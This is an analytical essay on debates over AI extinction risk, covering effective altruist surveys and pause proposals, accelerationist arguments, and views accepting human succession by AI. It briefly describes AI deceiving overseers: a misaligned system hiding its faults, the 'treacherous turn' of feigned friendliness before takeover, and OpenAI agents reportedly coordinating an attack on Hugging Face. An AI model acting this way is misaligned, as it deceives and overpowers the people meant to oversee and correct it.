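Many people who saw Hubinger's post took it for advertising. Axios reported that some called it calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. By this reasoning, a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and therefore worth buying. Other critics suspect that executives talk about extinction to distract people from the harm AI does now, or to get regulations that a large company can afford but a small rival can't, which economists call regulatory capture.

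Scott Alexander answered the general charge in October 2026, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. His main evidence was the high estimates in the latest AI Impacts survey. Most respondents were academics, who don't profit when Anthropic's share price rises.

Older surveys support him. Experts polled in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI existed, already saw a serious risk, and AI Impacts first found the worry among researchers in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. So the companies can't have invented the worry, and it is closer to the truth to say that people who already had it founded them.

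The survey of academics is a strong reply to the claim that extinction risk is a corporate fiction, but it can't show whether companies now exploit the fear of extinction for commercial ends. Executives can do that even when the fear is sincere and they share it.

The more careful critics make only that second claim. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), his summary of the article, adds that Amodei was "very concerned about all this" but not concerned enough to delay the sale. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, but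 METR has no such power over Anthropic.

Amodei's writing gives this criticism some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. His second essay says that many recruits join Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. He calls this a "race to the top", meant to make safety profitable. A company that succeeds in this will profit from its warnings even if they are sincere, so evidence that Anthropic benefits from its reputation can't settle whether it is sincere.

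Some of the warnings look like poor marketing, though, because few companies would advertise that they have no plan for controlling their future product. The essay also brought Anthropic into conflict with a president whose government can restrict its sales. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence for either side, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose anything that might go wrong.

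The regulatory capture charge is easier to test, since Amodei has said what he wants the law to contain. He argues that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that companies should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply. A company looking for protection would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who follows it. Still, audits and embedded evaluators would cost a new company a larger share of its income than Anthropic. Like most safety regulation, from aircraft to medicines, such rules can favour large companies even when nobody designed them to.

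The distraction charge is weaker, at least against these essays. Amodei writes about cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption alongside loss of control. Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. To show that talk of extinction distracts from those complaints, a critic would need evidence that people care less about them after hearing it.

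If a speaker's interests are a reason to discount warnings, they are equally a reason to discount reassurance. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so Huang profits from a faster AI race. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Altman has interests on both sides. He delayed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

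Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than words, but they are hard for outsiders to measure. Putting off a training run for six weeks is a significant sacrifice only if the company would otherwise have been ready in November. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid speeding up other developers, but a company would do the same whether it was worried about a race or protecting valuable trade secrets. Critics can't show that the warnings are insincere, but it is also unclear whether the companies would give the same warnings if they stood to lose by them.

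The marketing theory does not easily explain Coxon's actions. He gave up his job at Anthropic shortly before the company went public and used the attention to accuse it of racing.

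## How seriously do effective altruists take the risk, and do they agree on what to do?

Effective altruists rank AI among the world's most important problems, and those who specialise in existential risk typically put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at about one in four. But the movement as a whole gives about as much weight to poverty and disease as to AI. The members most afraid of AI also disagree about whether to join the companies that build it, slow them down or shut them down.

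### How AI became a priority

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom estimated that loss at 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Pierson and Gibert recount Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's 2021 argument that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions.

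These arguments explain why extinction would be so bad, but not how likely it is. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the movement, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty and from nuclear war at one in a thousand. These are personal judgements, but anyone who accepts even their rough proportions will put AI first among these risks.

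Open Philanthropy, the main EA funder, increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022. Pierson and Gibert report that most EA funding in 2022 still went to global health and wellbeing.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the movement, said it shifted again in 2024 and 2025 to focus on AI itself, sometimes without any appeal to longtermism. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone within her lifetime can find that alarming without considering future generations.

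### What ordinary members think

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys effective altruists. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports how about 1,850 people rated different causes. AI risk and global health tied for first place. About 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority, and 35% gave AI the highest rating, compared with 30% for global health and 21% for animal welfare. In 2015, global health was clearly ahead.

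Respondents also divided up the movement's resources, on average giving 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. The most engaged members gave 39% to longtermist causes, while the less engaged gave 30% to those causes and 46% to helping people in the near term.

The same survey shows some of the reasons people work on other causes. People who gave AI a high priority tended to think that the very long-term future matters most, and to be comfortable with projects that will probably achieve nothing but could achieve a great deal. People who rejected those ideas tended to favour global health, where a malaria charity can measure how many children survive. Nobody can measure whether a research grant has prevented extinction. People who thought ants might well feel pain gave animals a higher priority. Someone can therefore choose to work on malaria or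 factory farming instead of AI without having a low p(doom).

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. Only about 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermism was good, and about 35% thought it wasn't. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more enthusiastic. Rethink Priorities objected that in its own larger samples, which included over 500 employees of EA organisations, the people most involved put AI risk and biosecurity first.

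Respondents to the smaller survey rated how promising each cause was, and they could call them all promising. Rethink Priorities asked about resources, which is a better test of priorities. Still, the smaller survey is good evidence that many committed members are unhappy with the shift.

### What the specialists estimate

The EA Survey's questions about priorities didn't cover the probability of extinction. The best recent evidence on that comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

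When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, with a hundred-year limit, the median answer was 5%. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so its 25% also includes nuclear war and everything else, though most of the published comments were about AI. It's also unclear how much of the 25% is for extinction. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values.

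A larger reason for the gap is that people who work on existential risk mostly do so because they think it is high. For example, if 1,000 people studied the question, 900 might conclude that the risk is 2% and 100 that it is 40%. If half of the worried group and 2% of the others then made it their career, the field would have 50 people who say 40% and 18 who say 2%. The median estimate would be 40% in the field but 2% among everyone who studied the question. The specialists may still be right, since they have thought about it for longer than most. But their agreement adds little evidence, because the field attracted people who already agreed. One critic of the summit survey guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

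An older survey shows how much the results depend on who is asked. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, or had recently left OpenAI. He got 44 responses. Researchers had asked a similar group a related question the year before.

| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
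|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future, through too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future, because AI didn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

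MIRI's staff gave much higher answers to Bensinger's second question than OpenAI's, whose mean was about 21%. MIRI's staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. That can't fully explain why Bensinger's median was 30% and the earlier survey's was 10%, because respondents from Bensinger's other named organisations still had a median of 26%. The earlier survey also listed fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

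Bensinger's wording also covered futures in which everyone survives but humanity achieves far less than it could have, so his 30% is not a probability of extinction, and the summit's 25% does not show that specialists have become less worried.

The summit's attendees also rated whether various problems should get more or less of the field's resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent dictatorship, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents could still have thought misalignment important, since it already gets much of the field's attention and some may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem meant less for another. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving misalignment more resources, while those who expected it later wanted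 to give it less.

Advocacy and policy were among the areas attendees most often said needed significantly more money. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. The survey didn't offer a pause as an option, but one attendee wrote that it should have been its own category and deserved much more money.

### Joining the companies or opposing them

The nearest thing to a vote on how fast AI should be developed is an informal poll on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* drew 39 votes on policy. Of these, 13% were for never building AGI, 26% for pausing now in some form and 21% for pausing if a particular threshold or event occurred. Another 31% favoured other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up a safer American company. The voters were self-selected and each vote counts for more than 2.5 percentage points, so the poll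 is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is.

A second question, about personal conduct, got 27 votes. Between 67% and 74% of voters thought it acceptable to work at an AI company, and about half of these accepted jobs that make models more capable. Someone can consistently want AI paused and approve of working for its developers. Safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and if the cautious ones stay away, the companies can carry on without them.

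Holly Elmore, a former EA organiser who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects this reasoning. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she argues that useful technical safety work will come only after a pause, when outside regulators have real power. She thinks people who join the companies to change them are quickly captured and then rationalise the work together. She also objects to judging her movement by whether it wins a complete pause, because she thinks public pressure can also make weaker safety measures easier to pass.

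One effective altruist replied that the two sides mostly disagree about a few uncertain facts, such as how the public would respond to a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside AI companies, and how large the risk is. Another asked what PauseAI's campaigns had achieved and at what cost. Elmore answered that the disagreement goes deeper, because effective altruists assume AI safety means staying on good terms with the industry.

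Her warning about capture is reasonable, but it doesn't show that everyone who takes such a job stops thinking independently. Hubinger said publicly that his own employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence, though his case doesn't show that criticism from inside changes what a company builds.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The most detailed EA-linked proposal for pacing AI development is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They recommend a policy they call Plan A and describe year by year what might happen if the United States and China adopted it. In their scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

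Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which come from only a few factories. They then trace the existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of the existing chips. After that, they raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts, keep these in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment.

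In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gave four principles: buy time, publish all AI research, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. Under the last principle, countries would destroy the data centres built since the deal if it broke down. Otherwise, because the world would go on making chips during the delay, the race could restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster.

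Kokotajlo thinks alignment would take years, even though companies usually fix faults in weeks. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks a misaligned system could hide its faults, so developers can't rely on trial and error. He also expects developers to have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a plan like theirs only a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He prefers the plan because he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

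Alexander gives several reasons not to delay much longer. Arms-control treaties tend to lapse, and the last major one between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Training also gets cheaper, so eventually anyone with a modest computer cluster could break the rules. The danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics also adds up each year that people wait for AI to help prevent them.

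*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a slowdown can do harm if it comes too early. Five years spent studying models close to the dangerous level could reduce the risk more than ten years on much weaker ones. A wasted pause would also use up political support and any lead over less careful rivals.

Many readers wanted a longer halt. *AI 2040* describes an alternative, Plan S, which would aim to gain more than 25 years. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that controlling data centres isn't enough, because somebody may publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on ordinary hardware. He wanted to restrict the publication of AI research and eventually ban the research itself. He put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading companies continued as they were.

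The authors' side replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers and would weaken the deal, since two governments that knew of such a method could each run it in secret. Another reader wanted to use the extra decades to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. The reply was that this would take at least thirty years to reach most people and that cleverer people might also race. But the authors said that the longer halt, Plan S, might be better than their own plan.

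Nobody in this exchange thought the present course was safe. The participants mostly argued about how long a treaty would last, how quickly AI would become cheap to train, and what people would do with the time the treaty gave them.

### A ban or many smaller measures

MacAskill disagrees with those who see a ban as the only real option. Responding to Bensinger's criticism in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", giving 1–40% as an example. He favors many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He worries that campaigning only for a global ban draws people away from easier gains or convinces them that the situation is hopeless. He recalls a potential donor, rich enough to double the philanthropic funding for AI safety, who dismissed the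 subject, thinking it meant stopping AI.

A supporter of a ban replied that these easier gains don't count as gains if they leave the risk above 50%. MacAskill asks how anyone can be sure that only a ban would make a difference, and his opponent asks how anyone can be sure that a ban is unnecessary. Two people with the same p(doom) can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks partial measures could halve the risk and the other thinks they would barely change it.

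MacAskill even leans slightly towards faster development now, because he thinks that if the intelligence explosion came sooner, a shortage of chips would slow it more and society would recognise the danger earlier. He still wants to slow the explosion itself when it comes, and says the option to slow AI down will be extremely valuable. Bensinger at first thought MacAskill was fairly content with the status quo. After another researcher corrected him, Bensinger said that agreement on issues like government oversight and the possible need for a halt mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher.

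Values may also affect support for slowing AI down. According to Cameron Berg, one of the researchers behind the survey of active effective altruists, the alignment researchers in a companion survey broadly supported pausing AI or slowing it dramatically. Of the personality traits and moral values his team examined, the best predictor of their answers was how much they valued liberty. This is a correlation in one sample, so it doesn't show that valuing liberty affected their answers.

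### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad admires EA's work on poverty and health but thinks its members overestimate existential risk and the good they can do by reducing it. In his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he doubts that self-improving AI would lead to runaway growth, because improvements become harder to find and the slowest part of the process limits the overall pace. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is some evidence against him, but a doubled rate is still far from runaway growth.

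Another of his papers, *High risk, low reward*, points out that the more dangerous every century is, the less is gained by surviving one of them. This is a problem for people who think the risk is high and also appeal to the size of the future. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction in every century. If humanity gets through this one, it can expect to last about five centuries, including this one. With a billion lives per century, as in Bostrom's calculation, that comes to five billion lives, where Bostrom had 10<sup>16</sup>. Cutting this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> then saves 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. If the risk were only 0.1% per century, the same cut would save 10,000.

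Defenders can reply that the danger won't last. If humanity gets through a "time of perils" and the risk then falls almost to zero, we can again expect a long future, and Bostrom's large numbers apply again. Alexander describes a version of this in his account of Plan A, in which aligned AI eventually controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to launch them without good reason. Thorstad considers the time of perils one of the movement's most speculative ideas, and it does require a lot of confidence about centuries that nobody can observe.

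Another reply counts only people alive today. Cutting the chance of extinction in the next few decades by one percentage point would save about 80 million of them in expectation. Thorstad's arithmetic therefore weakens arguments from tiny reductions in risk far more than it weakens the case of someone who thinks the danger is large, close and preventable. To answer that person, he has to show that the risk is small or that the proposed measures won't work.

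He also told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying over extinction has hindered more ordinary regulation. His example was a California bill on AI safety. After it failed, he said, problems such as deepfake pornography went without the rules they needed. But California's governor signed laws against sexual deepfakes in September 2024, the same month he vetoed the main AI safety bill. Pierson said there seemed to be plenty of jobs and attention for AI's other risks.

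Thorstad's claims about the reaction in Silicon Valley are better supported. He blames effective altruists for the attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023, which threatened the value of employees' shares. He says people in the industry who had supported the movement then began to worry about what it might cost them.

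## What do accelerationists think about extinction risk?

Accelerationists give at least five reasons for wanting AI sooner, and only one depends on the risk of extinction being tiny. Someone could think AI has a fair chance of killing everyone and still want it sooner because they expect China to build it anyway, or because they fear an all-powerful government more than a rogue AI.

| Reason for speed | Can someone who thinks extinction likely hold it? | What would weaken it most |
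|---|---|---|
| AI won't kill us | No | AI systems that pursue dangerous goals of their own |
| Delay costs more lives than it saves | Yes, if delay would barely lower the risk | Evidence that extra time makes AI much safer |
| Central control is the greater danger | Yes, if control would lead to something as bad | A disaster that competing AIs fail to contain |
| Slowing down hands the lead to China | Yes, if China would carry on regardless | A deal with China that each side can check |
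| Replacement by AI is acceptable or good | Yes | A change in what the person values |

People often combine these reasons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose essays are the best-known statement of the accelerationist case, has used all of them except the last.

### How e/acc began

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022 (The New Atlantis, *Tech Strikes Back*). Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out its philosophy. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI start-up Extropic. Verdon thinks people who warn of doom are wrong and are also taking humanity in the worst possible direction (Adams and Hoffman, 2024, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*).

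Verdon described the movement's origins in a live discussion transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that he and a few others who talked online about the meaning of life bonded when they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on everyone who wants to control other people's lives. This is one man's casual recollection, but it suggests that the movement's hostility to being controlled was there from the start and did not come from a careful estimate of the risk.

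### "AI doesn't want"

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen argued that the risk is negligible. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Animals fight to survive because they evolved to, he argued, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also called the fear unscientific, asking what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

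LeCun and Pinker make a similar argument from evolution, and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026 weakens Andreessen's version as much as theirs. A system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program, for example, plays to win without having any feelings about winning. How dangerous an AI could become depends on how capable and how controllable it is, and we can't determine either from the fact that it is a machine.

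His question about testing was reasonable in 2023. The sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study partly answered it by naming results that would change their minds, such as real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. His own prediction that AI will never develop dangerous goals is no easier to test in advance.

The toaster argument also covers only one route to extinction. Andreessen agreed that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he mentioned biological weapons. He answered that making such weapons is already a crime and that governments should use AI for defence. Punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to die along with everyone else, so stopping one depends almost entirely on the defences. We don't know whether AI will help defenders more than attackers, and someone unsure of this can't call the total risk negligible.

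By 2026 Andreessen was also making a different argument, that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect because the world is messy and made up of eight billion people (a16z, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, 2026). This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as a normal technology, and it is much harder to dismiss. But it fits awkwardly with his complaint, discussed in Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation and policy choices. If slow adoption is part of what keeps AI safe, removing the barriers that slow it would make AI less safe.

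### The lives that delay would cost

In October 2023 Andreessen published another essay, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). His examples included car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), this would have been a powerful argument that slowing technology is riskier than developing it, if he had stopped there. But he went on to list "existential risk" as one of the names for what he called a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and life.

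Andreessen thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero, so he sees no need to weigh the lives AI would save against the lives a delay might save. Someone who takes the risk seriously has to make that comparison, and the manifesto doesn't explain how. If withholding a technology that would have saved lives is murder, as the manifesto claims, it is hard to see why releasing one with a 5% chance of killing everybody would not be.

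Another objection is that the manifesto treats AI as one thing. A government could limit the training of the most powerful general models but not the narrower systems that read scans or steer cars, so AI could still save some lives during a slowdown. An accelerationist can reply that scientists increasingly use general models for research, so limiting those would delay some medicine too. The reply seems right, but it only shows that slowing frontier AI would lead to some deaths that AI could have prevented, which few people deny.

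### Central control and open competition

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founding e/acc document, is mostly about control. It presents companies, states and markets as organisms that adapt to their surroundings, and capitalism as a form of intelligence. It argues that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly see, and that even with total surveillance they would be limited to plans simple enough for humans to understand. It also calls central authority fragile, because the whole structure fails if the people at the top become corrupt.

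Verdon and bayeslord support this with Fisher's theorem of natural selection. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy consists of companies growing at 10% a year and the other half of companies that don't grow. Average growth starts at 5% and rises as the faster companies make up more of the economy, at first by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. If a regulator made every company grow at exactly 5%, the average would stay at 5%. Verdon and bayeslord think regulation suppresses the variety that makes improvement possible.

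This is a good argument for letting many firms try many things, as long as each failure stays small. Selection works by removing failures while the rest survive. If one failed experiment kills the whole population, nobody is left to benefit from the lesson. Also, fitness in the theorem means success at growing or reproducing, which could come at the expense of human welfare.

Defenders of open competition can argue that many rival AIs would keep one another in check, so no single failure would be fatal. That may hold for some threats, such as an AI trying to corner a market. It is less convincing for an engineered virus, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while defenders have to protect billions of people.

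Accelerationists are not the only people who fear concentrated power. Attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security were more in favor of putting additional resources into preventing a human takeover aided by AI than a takeover by misaligned AI. They differ from accelerationists mainly over the remedy. Andreessen argued in 2023 that stopping AI would require a world government that monitors every computer, which would leave no free society to protect. He also warned that sincere reformers lend credibility to big companies that want regulation to keep competitors out. The chip controls proposed in *AI 2040* would need far less surveillance than he imagined, but they would still give two governments joint control over the most powerful technology in the world. An accelerationist could understand the risk of extinction and still find that alarming.

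### The race with China

Andreessen dismissed the fear of killer AI in his 2023 essay and ended it with what he called the "single greatest risk of AI", that China wins and the West does not. He expects the Chinese government to use AI to control its own population and to export the same system. He proposed copying Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy and developing AI as hard and fast as possible.

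The US government now makes a similar argument. In its memos on AI strategy, the War Department said that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". Unlike Andreessen in his toaster argument, the department accepts that military AI may not do quite what its makers intend, but considers that a risk worth taking.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, thinks the race is the greatest danger. In an older Time profile, he predicted that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. That figure is a personal guess, but his reasoning would hold even if the chance were lower. Countries that fear losing have less time to test their systems, and winning does little good for a country that can't control what it has built.

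The usual reply is that an American slowdown wouldn't end the race, and might only mean that a less accountable government faces the same dangers first. The strength of this argument depends on whether the US and China could agree to slow down together and check on each other. *AI 2040* proposes such a deal but gives a plan like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely could therefore still favour racing, and might change her mind if China signed a treaty. A treaty would make less difference to Andreessen, because he sees little danger for it to prevent.

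### Would it be bad if AI replaced us?

A minority of accelerationists would accept the end of humanity, or would not regard it as the worst outcome. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Verdon and bayeslord, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of that energy. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a technological civilisation does it better still. E/acc aims to follow this tendency, which Verdon and bayeslord call the "will of the universe". They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds could just as well run on machines.

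Accelerationism has no allegiance to biological life, so its supporters have little reason to object if humans disappear and other minds continue. They do not say that AI should kill people. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist, and someone with that outlook might hope that humans will gradually become machines.

One reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her body to feed younger living things. The doctor's science might be accurate, but you would still want another doctor. Physics may describe what tends to happen, but that doesn't mean anyone should help it along, just as the fact that a forest fire uses up energy quickly is no reason to start one.

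Verdon and bayeslord offer a partial answer when they write that human intelligence would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had feared being superseded. This is true, and it shows that replacement can lead to something valuable, but the ancestors would have been right to fear it, because they are gone. Verdon and bayeslord also say there is no need to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because these would lose out to conscious ones. If that is wrong, the universe could fill with machines that feel nothing, which would be a disaster even by e/acc's own standards. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines.

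Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to thermodynamics. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The same article reports that Google co-founder Larry Page has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". The evidence for Page's views is weaker because it comes from other people's accounts, whereas Sutton stated his publicly.

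Sutton has said that succession is inevitable, which is a forecast. He has also said that human extinction would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". This is a value judgement, and he could hold it while doubting that humans are holding the universe back. Someone who accepts both claims could agree with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would end humanity but disagree that this is a reason to stop building it.

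### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

*Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, September 2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies are a greater threat to humanity than accelerationists are. Utilitarians believe the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If future AIs could be far happier and more numerous than people, a utilitarian might prefer a universe full of AIs. An accelerationist who wants the fittest minds to win would prefer the same thing for a different reason, but Hendrycks thinks utilitarians have more influence and sound kinder.

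An invented example shows why he is worried. Suppose that keeping humans in control is certain to produce one unit of future wellbeing. Handing control to AIs has a 50% chance of producing 100 units and a 50% chance of killing everyone and producing none. The handover is worth 50 units on average, so someone who only maximises expected wellbeing would choose it despite the 50% chance of extinction.

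Hendrycks imagines a similar choice in politics, in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. In his scenario, a utilitarian at an AI company thinks this would forfeit an enormous amount of future happiness, and releases AIs capable of taking over. Hendrycks quotes the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", though Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruling the world.

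Hendrycks relies on Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, for an estimate of how many people in AI would accept human extinction. Critch estimates that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept it because they think AI will be a morally better successor, and one in twenty because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's impressions, not survey results. Much of the rest of Hendrycks's evidence concerns personal ties, such as the marriage between Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Holden Karnofsky. Such ties show that ideas from effective altruism have reached people with power over AI, but not that anyone would trade human survival for happy machines. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

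Some effective altruists accept part of the criticism. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, whose author had complained of unfair stereotypes of the movement, calls this criticism fair and well informed and says that effective altruists need an answer to it.

Effective altruists have spent years and a great deal of money trying to prevent human extinction, which suggests that they care about it. Utilitarians can also want humans to stay in control, because they doubt that AIs will feel anything or fear that AIs will suffer. In the invented example, someone who gives AIs only a 1% chance of having any wellbeing would value the handover at half a unit, and so would keep humans in charge. This answer is incomplete, because changing the 100 units to 10,000 would favour the handover again. Utilitarians who refuse such gambles usually also rely on something else, such as respect for people's rights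 or distrust of arguments that use huge made-up numbers.

Hendrycks wants the government to consider blocking utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research. This remedy is also questionable because it would have officials judge the moral philosophy of private employees, which is close to what e/acc's founders feared from central control.

### Speed with a brake, and speed without one

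Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a middle position a month after Andreessen's manifesto. In *My techno-optimism*, he agreed that technology has mostly been very good for people and that delaying it does harm. But he treated AI as a special case because a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, while even a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic would probably leave some. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic.

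Buterin wants technologies that protect people to advance faster than those that help attackers. His examples include air filters and vaccines against pandemics, and software that is much harder to hack. Andreessen also wants AI to be used for defence, but he expects free markets and rapid progress to supply most of what people need. Buterin thinks profit alone will not push technology in the right direction.

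In a follow-up in January 2025, he favoured making companies and users legally liable for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. That would slow AI far more than the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require. The word "accelerationist" can therefore be a poor guide to someone's view of extinction. Critics from either side can still object that the same discovery often serves both attack and defence, as in virus research, so somebody has to decide which projects count as defensive.

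The founders of Mechanize came from circles that take extinction risk seriously, but chose to accelerate AI anyway. They have argued that full automation will come regardless of what any one company does. One of them, Matthew Barnett, has explained to effective altruists why he spends so much time arguing against claims about AI risk. He doubts the "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI pretends to be friendly while weak and takes over by surprise once strong. He thinks it more likely that no individual AI will ever be powerful enough to overthrow the world's governments this way. He expects misaligned AIs to join society and pursue their goals within it.

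So Barnett's view doesn't depend on alignment succeeding. He can agree with Yudkowsky that AIs will end up with goals nobody intended, and still disagree with the next step in Yudkowsky's argument. His view is less reassuring about AIs that act together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. It also doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which requires no surprise attack and could happen through the kind of integration he expects.

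### The reaction of autumn 2026

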